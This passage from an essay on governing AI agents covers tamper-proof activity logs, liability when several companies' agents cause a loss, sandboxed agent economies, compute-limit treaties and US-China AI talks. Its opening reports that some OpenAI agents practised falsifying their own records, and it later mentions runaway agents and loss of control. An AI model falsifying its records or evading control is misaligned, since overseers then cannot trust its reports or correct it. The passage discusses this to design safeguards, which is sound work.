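Investigators also need records of what agents did, kept where the agents can't change them, since some of OpenAI's agents practised falsifying theirs. Anthropic plans to collect the logs of all its critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour. This would help with agents inside Anthropic, but when agents from several companies interact, each company has only some of the records, so someone would need the right to combine them.

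The law would then have to decide who pays. Suppose one company's agent finds a customer's password, another company's agent passes it on, and a third company's agent uses it to empty the customer's account. Each company can blame the other two. The law could let the victim claim the whole loss from any of them and leave the companies to divide the bill. This would give every operator a reason to care which agents its own agents deal with. But it wouldn't deter a firm that can't pay, since a firm worth £1 million loses no more from a claim for £1 billion than from one for £1 million. Governments could require such firms to buy insurance, as they do with drivers.

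People could also limit the damage by giving agents a market of their own. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) call this a "sandbox economy". They classify such economies by whether people designed them or they emerged spontaneously, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily transactions inside them affect the human economy. They expect that without deliberate action, a vast and highly permeable agent economy will emerge. They discuss how people might design a steerable one, for example by using auctions to divide resources fairly among agents.

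A completely sealed market is the safest. If AI agents trade tokens that can't buy anything outside the market, no one loses money when it crashes, but the agents also can't do useful things like order a patient's medicine. A fully open market offers all the benefits, but a fault in it can spread to food prices or pensions before anyone understands what is happening.

An arrangement in between might limit how much can cross the border. Suppose agents hold tokens worth £100 million and can convert at most £1 million a day into real money. If people take three days to notice a fault, they lose at most £3 million. But a hospital's agent that urgently needs £5 million of vaccine has to wait five days or find a person who can lift the limit. The limit gives no protection if people lift it whenever an agent asks.

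The barrier around the agents' market can treat information and goods differently. People would be safer if they could see everything that happens in the market while the agents could affect little outside it. Total separation would prevent people from seeing in, and they would know as little about the agents as OpenAI's managers did in early July. To work, the barrier would have to cover every route out, including shared services that nobody thinks of as part of the market.

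### Agreements between countries

A country that restricts its developers faces the same problem as a company that stops alone. Stix and colleagues point out that a permanent loss of control would affect every nation even if it began in only one, so each nation has a selfish reason to prevent the others from causing it. But each would still prefer that the others make the sacrifices needed to prevent it.

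Proposals for international limits often concentrate on computing power, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find out what researchers know. If a treaty banned training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second would need about 79 years to reach the limit. Sixteen such chips would need about five years, and a thousand would need about a month. Inspectors could safely ignore somebody with a handful of chips, but they would have to find every data centre with hundreds.

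The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would use such limits to halt progress towards superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tracked AI chips, verified what people used them for and banned research likely to lead to superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI. The institute admits that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

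Verification would have to be good because the gains from cheating could be so large. If inspectors had a 20 percent chance each year of discovering a secret data centre, it would have about a one in three chance of staying hidden for five years, which might be long enough to finish a forbidden training run. Inspectors would be more likely to find it if they used several independent methods, such as chip sales records, satellite pictures and reports from employees.

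Some governments might fear a rival's success with AI more than an accident. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what could happen if other countries thought powerful AI would let the United States threaten their survival. Those countries might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. The United States could try to reassure them by committing not to use AI in this way.

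This is a commitment problem, and Patell and Guest think AI makes it unusually hard. If breaking a promise would bring a country lasting dominance, rivals may doubt that it would keep its word just to protect its reputation. Its leaders may also be replaced, or change their minds once they have so much power. But rivals are uncertain about all this, which makes them easier to reassure. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such dominance is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would achieve it if so, and a 50 percent chance that it would then abuse it. The overall risk is 12.5 percent. If reassurance reduces the chance of abuse to 30 percent, the overall risk falls to 7.5 percent. A rival that would attack at 10 percent then has no reason to, even though it still doesn't trust the United States.

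Actual diplomacy has been more modest. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue is meant to let the two countries share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). China welcomes the talks but wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to its foreign ministry (quoted in Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

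An alert channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but only if each government learns about the incident. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably employ technical staff for the purpose. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the channel's staffing and what would happen after an alert were not public. The channel would not require anyone to shut a system down.

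After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would limit one very dangerous use of AI if each side could tell whether the other was complying. But a person might be involved without making the decision, for example by approving an AI's plan in ten seconds.

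That same week the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries (Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes the new rule). Such limits hold back a rival without requiring any restraint at home. They might give American developers enough of a lead to slow down safely, and Anthropic promises to delay in that situation. But a government that values its lead may not want its companies to give up any of it to be more cautious, and Bessent called that lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A growing lead could also increase the fears that Patell and Guest describe.

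### Objections to strict control

Critics call strict limits on training unenforceable because the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling. If better methods make training three times as efficient every year, a run that takes 1,000 chips today will take about 37 in three years. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller data centres. Models that people have already downloaded would also remain available despite a limit on training.

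This is a good reason to doubt that limits on computing power could work forever. They could still give people more time, though its value would depend on how people used it. Enforcement doesn't have to catch everyone. The most capable models come from a few large companies with conspicuous data centres, and a law that reliably bound those companies would remove much of the pressure on each to race the others.

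Strict control could also concentrate power in whoever enforces it, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Separating the power to stop AI from the power to use it would partly address this, because an inspector who can halt a training run but can't run the model can't use it to seize power. Courts could review the inspector's decisions, and several countries could share the work of verifying a treaty. These precautions don't help much if a government exempts its own military projects, which are the ones a would-be dictator would want most. Licensing may also protect large companies from small competitors, so Anthropic suggests sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

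The remaining objection is that delay forgoes benefits. Suppose advanced AI would save a million lives a year. Delaying it for one year would mean a million deaths it could have prevented, while human extinction would kill about eight billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than one in 8,000. Anyone who takes extinction seriously at all will think a delay could easily do that.

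But the calculation depends on the delay making people safer. If one careful developer stops and its rivals carry on, the world may lose the benefits without reducing the risk. The delay may also achieve little if nobody uses the time to improve safeguards. And those who regard the risk of extinction as speculative won't accept that a delay reduces it by any particular amount. They could still support measures that sacrifice few benefits and don't require a decision on whether to halt AI altogether, such as tamper-proof records, reports of serious incidents and an outside evaluator with the right to stop a test.
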